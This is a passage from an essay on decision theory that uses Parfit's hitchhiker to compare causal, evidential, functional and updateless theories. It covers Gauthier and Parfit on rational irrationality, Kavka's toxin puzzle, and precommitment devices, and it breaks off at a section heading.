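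Updateless theories also have both a principle and a procedure. On the participant's version, an act is rational only if it belongs to the procedure that would produce the most expected value if the agent followed it all her life. This principle conflicts with the causal one, but the participant doubted that the conflict mattered much in practice, because both principles seem to recommend building similar machines.

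A defender of FDT replied that decisions made in a brain and in a machine raise the same questions, just as the rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators. The defender added that people working on FDT care mainly about the principle, and think it counts against a principle if those who accept it should want to stop following it. The first participant agreed about brains and machines, but said the distinction was between a claim about what makes decisions rational and a process for making them.

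This left them disagreeing about two attractive requirements. The first is that it is never rational to do something that will definitely make things worse, which rules out paying once you are at the cash machine. The second is that a correct principle should recommend adopting the procedure of following it. CDT fails the second when the driver is watching, and the updateless principle fails the first. The participant who leaned towards CDT thought it more important not to make things worse, but said that this was just an intuition. The exchange ended there, unsurprisingly, since no principle can meet both requirements when the driver is watching.

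### "Commitment theory"

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied (2026) proposes that defenders of updateless theories stop calling their subject decision theory. The post appeared in July 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed these theories. Schmied's first example is blackmail. A near-perfect predictor threatens to publish something embarrassing unless you pay 100 dollars. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he expects you to pay. Everyone agrees that you should commit in advance to not paying if you can, since he will then leave you alone.

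Schmied generalizes from this to what he calls "the great commitment", which is to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to doing. Someone who makes this commitment before her journey will pay the driver, even if she agrees with CDT that refusing is the rational act once she is in the city. Decision theory would then be about which choices are rational, while commitment theory would be about when to make your future self choose irrationally. Schmied thinks that people who find FDT absurd might accept almost all of its practical advice in this form.

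The suggestion that the theories answer different questions uses the relevance claim to reconcile the two sides, but people on both sides had reservations. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran was the most sympathetic. In a comment on Schmied's post, he wrote that CDT and FDT "are both right, but address different questions", one about the rational act and the other about the rational decision algorithm. Easwaran thinks Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm need not produce the rational act, contrary to our naive expectation, and he compares this to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism.

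Surprisingly, Schmied disagreed. He replied that defenders of FDT hold that the correct act is the one that looks irrational from the agent's position, and he thinks they are right. He sees commitment theory as a starting point for discussion. In the introduction to his sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he writes that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he goes on to defend.

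Yudkowsky also objected that a follower of CDT who makes a grand commitment does not become a follower of FDT, as the childhood report shows. A commitment made on CDT's grounds covers only predictions that it can affect, whereas FDT may recommend paying even if the driver formed his judgment years earlier. Schmied thinks this makes no difference to humans, because nobody has predicted any human's earlier self in enough detail. Yudkowsky also denied that FDT evaluates algorithms in the way Easwaran supposes. He said FDT treats the agent's algorithm as fixed and evaluates its possible outputs, one of which the agent is now determining.

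Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, had made a similar point in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and Open Philanthropy. An agent controls her policy but can't change her whole algorithm, he said, so it makes little sense for her to compare different algorithms. In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant traced the disagreement to what agents take themselves to be. He suggested that most decision theorists have never really considered the view "I am an algorithm", as opposed to "I am a physical object". If the hitchhiker is a physical object, she makes her choice only at the cash machine, but if she is an algorithm, she may also be making it wherever the driver works out what she will do.

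These replies make it hard to see FDT as answering only the question of what kind of agent to be. Its defenders also claim that the hitchhiker should pay once she has been rescued.

### What is left to disagree about

Another participant in the 2019 discussion wondered why we should still ask which theory is correct if everyone agrees that CDT never makes things worse and that an updateless theory is better as a general policy. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system can satisfy a certain set of attractive conditions, and perhaps no principle of rational choice can satisfy all the conditions we find attractive. The participant who leaned towards CDT granted that there might be no correct principle, but did not think the conflict between these conditions required that conclusion. Someone who finds that maximizing happiness sometimes requires torture will usually give up one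 of her moral principles and still believe that some acts are right.

The hitchhiker's choice gives a more practical reason to think that the question remains. Suppose she has read all these authors, uses their terms perfectly, and knows that refusing is the act with the best effects and that paying is part of the best policy. She still has to decide whether to pay, and neither fact settles whether she should be guided by the best act or the best policy. If a defender of FDT says only that paying belongs to the best policy, CDT's defenders can agree, and the dispute was merely verbal. But if he says that she has most reason to pay, they have to disagree.

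Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, resisted Schmied's peace offer for this reason. He thinks "rational" is about what we should do, and he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational while there is still hope for a theory on which we should always do what is rational. Schmied answered that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. This doesn't seem to help the hitchhiker in the city, where walking away is the rational decision but paying is the rational commitment.

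Another reply is that the relevance claim defines the decision problem too narrowly. The essay *Coherent Care* grants that it can be useful to treat decision theory as advice for someone facing a choice, but argues that a decision problem includes more than the moment of choice. Demski, replying to MacAskill, proposed that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some way of predictably getting agents into it. We should then judge agents by how they do in the whole arrangement. The driver who takes people to the hitchhiker's cash machine leaves behind almost everyone who would refuse to pay, so on Demski's proposal her problem includes what happens in the desert.

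It is reasonable to ask how the hitchhiker got there, and a follower of CDT can answer this as well as anyone. She knows all about the driver and the people he left behind, but she gives no weight to her own possible death in the desert because she knows it didn't happen. Demski's proposal would have her keep giving it the weight it had before the rescue. This is a substantive claim about how to choose, and calling the whole story "the decision problem" doesn't establish it.

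Someone might instead accept that EDT and CDT are right about acts, but object that a theory of choice should do more to help a person whose life is at stake. As stated, this objection is unfair, because both theories recommend that she become someone who will pay, if she can. A defender can add that the theories are no more to blame for her death than a doctor is when the only cure is out of reach.

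But the hitchhiker would refuse to pay the 1,000 dollars because she follows a theory that tells her to refuse, not because of a more usual obstacle such as physical weakness or a phobia. If she stopped following the theory and came to think that she should pay, the driver would probably take her. In her case, commitment to CDT prevents her from doing what CDT recommends in the desert.

CDT could still be true even if the hitchhiker would be safer had she never believed it. A witness to a robbery may be safer if he doesn't know who committed it, but his danger has no bearing on who did. Many people, however, expect a theory of rational choice to guide their lives, which nobody expects of the facts about a robbery. They can fairly count the hitchhiker's danger against CDT, even if they agree that refusing to pay has the best effects once she is in the city.

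## If it is rational to be someone who pays, is it rational to pay?

The hitchhiker's danger would count decisively against EDT and CDT if rationality always passed from a disposition to the acts it produces. The argument would be short:

1. It is rational for the hitchhiker to be someone who pays.
2. If it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.
3. So it is rational for her to pay.

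Followers of both theories accept premise 1 when the driver bases his decision on what he sees in the desert. They deny the conclusion, so they have to reject premise 2. If that premise is true, both theories are wrong about what to do at the cash machine, and we can establish the failure claim without settling who gets rich or which problems are fair. If it is false, it can be right to be a payer and wrong to pay, as MacAskill's Global CDT implies.

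Gauthier and Parfit argued about premise 2 for many years. Gauthier, who gave an early version of his argument in 1975, came to hold that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is best for the agent to have. Parfit attacked this view in *Reasons and Persons* and again in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001).

### Self-defeating and self-effacing theories

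Following a theory of rational choice can sometimes frustrate the aims it gives people. Sauchelli's *Introduction to the Collection* explains Parfit's terms for this. A theory is directly self-defeating if there are cases in which someone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve its aims less well than if she had not followed it. Parfit thinks the Self-interest Theory is only indirectly self-defeating, in that some people would be worse off if they were disposed never to do what they believe will be worse for them. A theory is self-effacing if it implies that people should believe some other theory.

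The hitchhiker would be better off without her tendency to refuse to pay. If she can lose it only by coming to believe that paying is rational, the Self-interest Theory implies that she should believe this, which makes the theory self-effacing too.

Parfit denies that any of this makes the theory false, because the theory gives each person only one ultimate aim, that her life go as well as possible. It does not also give her the aim of always acting rationally.

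Suppose the hitchhiker has a pill that would turn her into a payer. Taking it would give her a much better chance of survival, so it would be irrational not to. But if she takes it, she will probably pay $1,000 for nothing, which is also irrational according to the theory. Parfit accepts that people who can change their dispositions cannot always do what is rational according to the theory. He does not think this is unfair to them, because only their own desires and dispositions prevent them. According to the theory, they should do the best they can, which here means taking the pill.

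### The robber and the drug

Parfit's best-known example of what he calls rational irrationality is "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Ignoring the threat would be irrational, but giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him very irrational. The robber can now see that threats are pointless and that the man is in no state to call the police, so he has less reason to kill anyone. Until the drug wears off, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

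Parfit concludes that it is rational to take the drug but irrational to do what the man does under its influence. Gauthier answers that the crazy acts are rational on any view, because they benefit the man by convincing the robber. Parfit then changes the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, but it still results from the disposition that is best for the man at the time, and on Gauthier's view that is enough to make it rational. Parfit points out that even Hume required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, whereas this man is trying to frustrate his. The example seems to refute premise 2 as it stands.

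It is less clear that the example undermines the case for paying the driver. In a dispute with Lewis about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had argued that if a policy is rational, the acts necessary to it cannot be irrational. Parfit replies that the policy needs only the intention or disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". This fits the drugged man well, since the robber would leave just as quickly if the manuscripts survived. But as Greene argued, the driver needs to predict what the hitchhiker will do. If he is never wrong, a disposition to pay would not have got her out of the desert if she then failed to act on it at the cash machine.

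Parfit can still correctly say that paying does not bring about the rescue, but defenders of FDT deny that a rational act has to bring about the benefit. The robbery case is therefore compatible with a narrower principle that covers only dispositions that help us because someone correctly foresees the acts they lead to, and this principle is enough to support the failure claim.

### Constrained maximization

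In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer does whatever will serve her best each time she acts. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. Gauthier assumes that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often see what they intend. Straightforward maximizers would do best by seeming trustworthy and then cheating, but because others can often tell, they miss out on agreements that constrained maximizers can make. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer and to act like one. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay the driver, who has kept his side of the bargain.

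Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others. He suggested that being able to promise sincerely was still worthwhile, even though it meant keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit asks how sincerity would benefit us if insincere promises worked just as well.

Gauthier also had to explain why the advantages of a disposition should make the resulting acts rational. At first he argued from the standard Self-interest Theory, which implies that we should change our beliefs about rationality if the change would be good for us. Gauthier claimed that it would be good for us to accept his own theory, and concluded that his theory was true. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that if the Self-interest Theory is true, Gauthier's theory must be false, because the two are incompatible. And if the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter what it implies we should believe.

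Gauthier then dropped the first step and argued directly that we would do better if we accepted his view. Parfit replied that this gives us a practical reason to get ourselves to believe the view, but no evidence that it is true. A demon might reward people for believing that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. They would benefit from believing this, but it would still be false. Gauthier had also imagined a demon who rewards beliefs about rationality, and he agreed that such beliefs could be false.

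### From promises to threats

The principle that supports keeping promises also applies to less attractive dispositions. In another of Parfit's examples, two transparent people live on a desert island. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb, hoping to make the other his slave. The second can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Should the second man ignore this threat too, knowing that he will die if he does?

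In 1986 Gauthier accepted that he should, and wrote "We are unmoved." He later changed his view, and Parfit discusses three principles that he might hold. They have different implications for the islander and for a hitchhiker who has made herself a payer:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | Hitchhiker in the city | Islander facing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| (A) you acquired it because you reasonably believed it would make your life go better | Pay | Ignore the threat and die |
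| (B) you have reason to believe that acquiring it did make your life go better | Pay | Hand over the coconut, unless the disposition has already done him more good than it will now do harm |
| (C) you have reason to believe that having it now is making your life go better | Refuse | Hand over the coconut |

Gauthier moved from (A) to (B), and Parfit attacks (B) using the exception in the table. Suppose that becoming a threat-ignorer saved the islander's life some time ago, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. (B) still implies that he should let the bomb go off, because the disposition has on balance made his life better. Parfit stipulates that no other disposition, including one with an exception for fatal threats, would have protected him as well.

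Gauthier could avoid this result by retreating to (C), but then he would have to say that the hitchhiker should keep her money. Being trustworthy is useful to her while she is asking for a lift, but by the time she has to pay, she would be better off without this trait, if only for long enough to leave without paying.

The hitchhiker's promise makes the problem hard to see. The story excludes gratitude and honesty, but it is still easy to feel that she owes the driver the money, because he has kept his side of the bargain. The islander owes nobody anything. Parfit asks why he should go on ignoring threats, when this will get him killed, merely because doing so once saved him. But being a payer also saved the hitchhiker, and acting on the disposition now does neither of them any good. Anyone who says that she should pay because she gained from being a payer has to explain why the islander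 shouldn't die for the same reason. It isn't enough to reply that he would lose his life and she would lose only money, since (B) requires only that the past benefit outweigh the present loss.

### Gauthier's later test

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tries to separate promises from threats. He argues against an objector, possibly Parfit, who says that it can be rational to make yourself irrational. Gauthier finds no formal inconsistency in this view, but he thinks it is a mistake to accept that rational deliberation is self-defeating if another account avoids this result. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it selects and the acts it makes possible. Deliberating like a payer makes it possible to promise sincerely, which counts in its favor.

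By his test, when the time comes to act, you should keep a promise if you expect the best act compatible with it to leave you at least as well off as you would have been if you had never committed yourself. Otherwise, the promise has proved foolish, and you should do whatever is best now.

The rescued hitchhiker should pay, because paying leaves her with −1,000 and having no deal would have left her with −1,000,000. If she learns on arrival that the driver would have taken her for nothing, the figure for no deal becomes 0 and she may keep her money. But she can't refuse to pay merely because he would have accepted 500 dollars. Gauthier considers a buyer who offers 100 dollars for something the seller would have sold for 50. The deal still leaves the buyer better off than no deal, so he should pay the full amount. Sellers would be foolish to trust someone who paid only when he still thought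 his offer was the best he could have made.

Carrying out a threat normally fails this test. In Gauthier's example, a farmer threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless her neighbor keeps helping. If he stops anyway and she carries out the threat, she will have no usable lane. If she had not made the threat, she would have maintained the lane alone, which she prefers. So carrying out the threat would be irrational, and if she knows this, she can't sincerely make it.

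Gauthier had previously defended a simpler rule that resembles updateless evaluation. Under this rule, an agent should carry out a threat if it was rational to make it and things have turned out as she envisaged they might. He abandoned the rule because an agent whose threat has failed now knows that it made her life go worse, however reasonable it was to make it. The hitchhiker learns nothing like this when she reaches the city, since being there suggests that her promise worked.

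The new test can also prevent people from making useful promises. Suppose two farmers can help each other with the harvest. Working alone, the first gets 5 and the second gets 9. If they help each other, the second gets 10, and the first gets 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing with probability 0.2. The first farmer would gain on average, since 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 is more than 5. But if he is unlucky and gets nothing, he has done worse than he would have alone, so the test doesn't require him to help the second farmer. She would then get nothing for her help. She can therefore expect only 0.8 × 10 = 8 from the deal, which is less than 9, so she prefers to work alone.

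Gauthier deals with this by applying the test to whole policies of promising and threatening, which can be worth having even if they sometimes turn out badly. He still rules out "apocalyptic" threats, whose failure would do the threatener more harm than the whole policy could do good. But if Parfit's islander would have died long ago without his policy of ignoring threats, he is better off for having had it, even if it kills him now. The test therefore still seems to imply that he should let the bomb go off.

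MacIntosh (2013) makes the opposite criticism of Gauthier. He argues that Gauthier's theories end up agreeing with the orthodox theory about which acts are rational, and so count neither promises nor threats as rational. He thinks the correct theory would count both.

### The toxin puzzle

Both sides agree that the hitchhiker would benefit from intending to pay, but it is not obvious that she can form that intention. Gregory Kavka raised this problem in 1983 with his toxin puzzle, which Gauthier retells. A scholar will put a million dollars in your bank account at midnight if he believes that you intend to drink a glass of toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin will make you miserably ill for a day but have no lasting effects. The scholar is very good at detecting intentions, and you keep the money whether or not you drink the toxin.

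A million dollars and a day's illness would be much better than nothing, and a million without the illness would be better still. So you have an excellent reason tonight to form the intention to drink, but tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational. If you know it would be, and you believe you are rational, it seems you can't sincerely intend to drink, so you don't get the money.

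Gauthier agrees that rational people can't intend to do what they believe will be irrational, but he thinks it is rational to drink the toxin. He imagines that you could spend the night tied to a couch, with a tube set to release the toxin into your mouth at eight. If the scholar accepted this as proof of your intention, the million would be worth a night's misery as well as a day's illness. Gauthier says it would be more rational just to make up your mind to drink and avoid the bad night, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

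His opponent can agree that making up your mind would be better than the couch, if you could do it. But the couch works by leaving you no choice in the morning, so it doesn't show that you would have a reason to drink if you were free to choose. Ken Levy also rejects Gauthier's solution in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*. He considers another argument for drinking, that your intention is a promise to yourself, and replies that an intention does not create that kind of obligation. He thinks Gauthier's argument fails because it does not rule out rational irrationality.

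Parfit thinks that people can sometimes become disposed to do what they believe is irrational, as the man who takes the drug does. But he allows that we might often need drugs or hypnosis, and that it might be easier if we believed the act was rational. We can't easily come to believe something just because the belief would be useful. So a hitchhiker who is convinced that CDT is true may have no way to become a payer, even though she knows that she should, whereas someone who already thinks that paying is rational can simply decide to pay.

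Even a sincere intention to pay might not save the hitchhiker. If she was going to change her mind at the cash machine, a good driver would predict this, and she would probably never get there. By contrast, someone who sincerely intended to drink the toxin and changed her mind overnight would keep both the million and her health.

### Should a theory recommend itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares give premise 2 a different form. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had precommitted. They also expect the correct decision theory to "endorse its own use", which CDT does not do. Under CDT, an agent should change how she will decide in future cases, if she can, but should keep following CDT in cases already under way, such as the one where the driver relies on a childhood report.

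According to Yudkowsky and Soares, some defenders of CDT accept this consequence and hold that it is rational to be inconsistent over time in this way. They name Simon Burgess, who discussed the matter in 2004, and James Joyce, with whom they spoke in 2015. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that our best theory of how to act endorses. Burgess and Joyce can reply that they apply the word to acts. The two sides could then agree on which procedure to adopt and still disagree about whether to pay.

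Kagan's objection to Gauthier does not work against this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares take CDT's advice to adopt another theory as a sign that CDT is mistaken, rather than assuming that CDT is true and following the advice. But they still need to show that a true theory would recommend itself, and Parfit's demon makes this hard to believe. The followers of any theory could meet a demon who punishes them for following it, and if the theory tells them to seek good outcomes, they would then have an excellent reason to accept something else.

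Parfit makes a similar point in reply to Gauthier's complaint that, on the Self-interest Theory, being rational can be a curse. Good reasoning about facts can also be a curse if someone rewards bad reasoning. Defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning is in our interests would avoid this, but it would not make crazy reasoning any better.

A defender of FDT can answer that the driver isn't like these demons, since he cares only whether the hitchhiker will pay. The demand would then be that a theory recommend itself in fair problems. But this is very close to the third premise of the argument from bad outcomes, that a correct theory would not leave its followers worse off in such problems. Someone who rejects that premise has no obvious reason to accept the demand. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from precommitment gets its force from the greater utility of FDT's followers.

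Gauthier's later theory doesn't always recommend itself either. An apocalyptic threat might save someone from serious misfortune, but if she deliberates as Gauthier proposes, she can't sincerely make it, because she knows she wouldn't carry it out. So she would expect to do better by deliberating differently. Gauthier concedes this, and concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will seem best from every point in time. An updateless theory would allow her to make the threat, but if the threat failed, she would have to carry it out and bring disaster on herself.

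## Can precommitment save followers of the two theories?

Precommitment, or binding, is a step taken now that makes a later act certain or adds a penalty for not doing it. A hitchhiker who binds herself in the desert to pay can be as likely to be rescued as someone who would pay without being bound. She can still think, as EDT and CDT imply, that a person who is free to keep the money should keep it.

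Both theories recommend that the hitchhiker bind herself to pay while she is still in the desert if doing so costs less than 979,010, since it raises her chance of rescue from 1% to 99%. They value binding equally because it is evidence of rescue only insofar as it causes rescue.

So both theories advise the hitchhiker to bind herself before she faces the driver, if she can. If she dies, a defender can say that she lacked an option that both theories would have told her to take. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, defend this diagnosis for the case of Satan's Apple. Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, in a finite time. If she takes infinitely many, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, gives the pieces utilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion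 a utility of −10. If Eve is sure that taking a piece won't influence her later choices, she does better to take it, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing every piece would have given her 0.

Eve may foresee all this and still be unable to prevent it. But if she could bind herself at the start to take only the first million pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden. Arntzenius and colleagues, who accept CDT, conclude that rational people who can't do this may be punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

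### What could bind her?

In Greene's statement of the case, the hitchhiker can't bind herself, and the driver can't make refusal cost her 1,000 dollars or more. If we relax these assumptions, she might use any of the following:

| Device | What it changes | What the driver has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contract | Payoffs: refusing leads to a court judgment | That a court would enforce it |
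| Escrow | Options: the money is out of her hands before she arrives | That a third party holds the money and will release it |
| Deposit | Payoffs: refusing costs her the thing she left with him | That she would give more than 1,000 dollars to get it back |
| Private penalty | Payoffs: refusing costs her a sum she has staked with a friend | That the friend would really collect |
| Changed motive | Preferences: she now wants to pay | That the new motive will last until she reaches the city |
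| Bare resolution | None of these | Whether she will stick to it |

If the courts sometimes fail to catch defaulters, a contract has to do more than enforce the debt. Let $p$ be the chance that refusing to pay leads to a judgment, and $F$ the total that the judgment costs her. She will pay voluntarily only if $pF > 1{,}000$. If the courts catch half of all defaulters, a judgment has to cost more than 2,000 dollars. If they order her to pay only the original 1,000, refusing costs 500 on average, and a follower of either theory will refuse to pay.

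Escrow works differently because it leaves her no decision to make in the city. But her money is in a bank there, so she would need a phone signal to transfer it. A deposit is easier to arrange. She could give the driver her passport, which might cost her 1,500 dollars in fees and trouble to replace. She would have to trust him to return it, but he has no use for it himself. If she gave him a watch that anyone would buy for 1,500 dollars, a driver who cared only about money would take her 1,000 dollars and keep the watch too.

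The drug or pill from the last section would work by changing her motives. If she comes to care more about paying this debt than about 1,000 dollars, paying will be rational under both theories, and she can follow either one throughout. The driver then has to judge how long the motive will last. It may also persist after she pays and lead her to pay other debts that she could have escaped.

It is much less clear that a bare resolution can help. Meacham distinguishes two ways to understand an agent's ability to bind herself. It may give her extra options, each of which takes her straight to the outcome of some plan, or it may give her extra willpower, so that she always does what she has planned. He points out that willpower doesn't help someone who always follows standard decision theory, because if she carries out a plan to do something the theory forbids, she is no longer following it.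 For the same reason, Arntzenius and colleagues think that a plan Eve can revise is useless to her, since after a million pieces she will have a compelling reason to take another.

They allow that an intention can be useful if it influences what you later do. They describe Fred, who has to say "0" or "1" infinitely many times and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is always indifferent between the two. If forming an intention at the start would make him more likely to win, it is irrational for him not to form it. Unlike Fred, the hitchhiker will have a positive reason to break her resolution, but people don't always act on their reasons. Suppose that resolving to pay gives her a 10% chance of paying, and that the driver predicts her choice with 99% accuracy. Her resolution is then worth a tenth of 979,010, or 97,901, and it would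 be worth less if she followed her theory more consistently.

### The price of a device

The value of binding depends on how well the driver can tell who is bound. If his accuracy is $q$, a device is worth

$$1{,}999{,}000q - 1{,}000{,}000$$

before we subtract its cost. At 51% accuracy this is still 19,490. A device that he can inspect may be worth more than 979,010, because he no longer has to rely on her face. If he always recognizes a valid contract and then takes her, she loses only the 1,000 dollars, so the contract is worth 989,000.

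Most devices also require foresight. Suppose the hitchhiker has to set one up before she leaves home, and she has a one in 10,000 chance of being stranded and meeting a driver like this. The device is worth about 98 dollars to her. If the chance is one in a million, it is worth less than a dollar, and she might reasonably not bother. Someone who had never thought of the possibility would not have a device.

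Yudkowsky and Soares complain that relying on precommitments made case by case is "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". The expense is a disadvantage. If a device costs 5,000 dollars, a hitchhiker bound by it expects −15,990, while someone who would pay without one expects −10,990. A defender of CDT can grant this, since it is again a point about which kind of person it is best to be. But because of the expense, precommitment can't give followers of the two theories everything a voluntary payer gets, even when it saves their lives.

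### When the driver has already judged her

CDT recommends a commitment only if it can still influence the prediction, so it gives the hitchhiker no reason to sign a contract if the driver relies on the childhood report described earlier. The same is true if he studied her through binoculars before she knew anyone was there and has already made up his mind without telling her his decision. In either case, signing can't affect whether he rescues her, but it could cost her 1,000 dollars.

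A general commitment that she made on her eighteenth birthday would cover the driver with the binoculars but not the one with the report. A defender of CDT treats the two drivers differently because her commitment could improve her chances only with the first, although this may seem arbitrary if they are equally accurate and make the same offer.

A very small influence is enough, though. Suppose the driver relies on the old report 99% of the time and looks at her face 1% of the time. Binding herself then raises her chance of rescue by 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098, which is worth $9,800. Since binding herself can cost her at most the $1,000 fee, CDT recommends it. It would still recommend it if he looked at her face just over once in a thousand times. So CDT advises against committing only when her commitment would have almost no influence on the prediction, and such cases are hard to find outside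 philosophy.

EDT recommends commitment even here, provided the hitchhiker doesn't know what the childhood report says, because binding herself to pay would be strong evidence that the report is favorable. A commitment is then worth the same 979,010 to her as it would be if the driver were looking at her face. Meacham describes the same contrast in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. A follower of EDT binds herself to take one box, while a follower of CDT who could do the same still takes both and ends up poor, because nothing she does can influence the forecast.

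If the hitchhiker has read the report, however, she learns nothing new about it by binding herself, so EDT gives her no reason to do so. Meacham considers an agent who has known what is in the boxes from the start, and he doesn't think her case is an embarrassment to EDT. She never expects to do better by taking one box, so she can't complain that her theory makes her give up something she once expected to gain.

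### Planning around a later refusal

The hitchhiker has a dynamic choice problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), someone has such a problem if a series of choices serves her concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to serving them. One of its examples is a person who wants to save for retirement but prefers one more small indulgence each time she could save. The saver's preferences reverse as the indulgence gets closer, but the hitchhiker's stay the same. She always prefers life to death and more money to less, and she would have agreed in the desert that a free ride is the best outcome.

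One approach in the literature on choice over time is sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts what she will later do and rejects any plan she would abandon. In the desert, the hitchhiker would like to promise, ride home and pay, but she predicts that she would not pay once she got home, so she rejects that plan. If someone offers her an enforceable contract, she buys it. Otherwise, she knows that she will probably die, and she has no better plan that she expects to carry out.

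A sophisticated chooser can thus bind herself if a means of doing so is available. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) traces the idea of sophisticated choice to an article by the economist Robert Strotz, who contrasted it with myopic choice, in which people ignore what they will do later. McClennen defends resolute choice, in which a person adopts the best plan and then carries it out because she adopted it, although nothing forces her to. A resolute hitchhiker would pay at the cash machine without a contract, saving whatever a contract would have cost.

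*Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) argues against the standard theory of rational choice that it lets people treat a rule as no more than a maxim, and so makes them settle for a second-best outcome. For the hitchhiker, that outcome is buying the device. Being resolute has the advantage of avoiding this, but it doesn't help followers of EDT or CDT, because a resolute hitchhiker who pays has stopped following either theory. Having planned to pay doesn't make paying cause anything good, as CDT requires, or make it good news, as EDT requires.

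Resolute choice also depends on an earlier plan. Suppose the driver found the hitchhiker unconscious and judged from her face and diary that she was the sort of person who would pay. When she wakes up in the city and hears his terms, she has no resolution to carry out. A resolute chooser could therefore keep the money, unless resolute choice also requires her to act on plans she would have made, in which case it no longer matters whether she made one.

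### Judging one moment at a time

Some philosophers would reject resolute choice because they deny that an earlier plan can matter in this way. Brian Hedden's *Reasons Without Persons* (2015) defends time-slice rationality, the view that what is rational for you at a given moment depends only on your state of mind at that moment. On this view, only momentary choices are rational or irrational, and no further standard applies to a series of them. Your earlier plans therefore have no more authority over you than a friend's plans for you would.

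Arntzenius and colleagues had taken a similar position. They considered whether a series of rational choices might be irrational as a whole, and replied that a standard for the whole series could not motivate anyone, because people only face particular decisions at particular times. To make this easier to accept, they imagined that Eve has infinitely many advisers, each deciding about one piece of apple in a separate cubicle. Adviser 37 knows that he can't influence the others, so he should tell her to take piece 37. The same reasoning applies to every other adviser, so Eve has to leave Eden although none of them made a mistake.

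Under both theories, the hitchhiker should sign a binding contract to pay the driver while she is in the desert, if one is available. Once she is in the city, she should keep the money if she is free to. If she dies in the desert, it is hard to say which recommendation was bad, especially since she never reached the city, where the second would have applied.

But this assumes that the hitchhiker should keep the money once she is in the city, which time-slice rationality doesn't imply. A follower of FDT can also decide one moment at a time. At the cash machine, she asks what would follow if her decision procedure had one output or another, and concludes that she should pay. Meacham constructs another rule that can favor paying and depends only on an agent's current beliefs and desires and the acts available to her. So Hedden's view rules out blaming the hitchhiker for the pattern of her choices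 and rules out paying merely because of an earlier resolution, but it leaves open which momentary choice is rational.

### Acting as though precommitted

Both theories recommend binding yourself in advance, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it must then be rational to act as though you had done so. The driver cares about whether the hitchhiker pays, so it makes no difference to him whether she pays because of a contract or without one.

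Yudkowsky and Soares support this by comparing predictors with diseases. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. If a follower of CDT were offered binding commitments that took effect early enough, she would accept one to take a single box in Newcomb's problem, because it makes a full box much more likely. She would turn down one never to smoke, because it does nothing to prevent cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems must differ in a way that matters to how we should choose. A defender of CDT can agree, since a commitment made before the forecast can influence the predictor, but nothing she does can influence the lesion. The two sides disagree about whether the difference still matters once the forecast has been made.

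Schwarz replies to the argument from precommitment as a whole. Someone who has bound herself to take one box doesn't decide to take it, because she has turned her future self into an automaton that will execute the plan. So a rational person may end up taking one box, but she can't rationally decide to. Similarly, a hitchhiker whose escrow agent pays the driver has made only one decision, to use escrow, and both theories approve of it.

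This reply doesn't cover devices that leave the hitchhiker a decision to make. If she has staked 2,000 dollars with a friend that she will pay, she still decides at the cash machine whether to do so. She pays because it is cheaper than refusing, as both theories recommend. Whether a device makes refusal impossible or expensive, the bound hitchhiker doesn't do what the argument is meant to show is rational, which is to give up 1,000 dollars freely when she would lose nothing by keeping it. The rationality of binding herself in either way doesn't imply that it is irrational to refuse when refusal is possible and free.

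The argument would also prove less than Yudkowsky and Soares want. A follower of CDT has no reason to precommit to paying the driver who has the binoculars, so the argument can't show that she should act as though she had. FDT may still recommend paying him. To get that result from CDT, we would have to ask what she would have committed to before he looked at her. In the case of the childhood report, we would have to go back to a time when she was too young to commit to anything.

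### Is a missing option an excuse?

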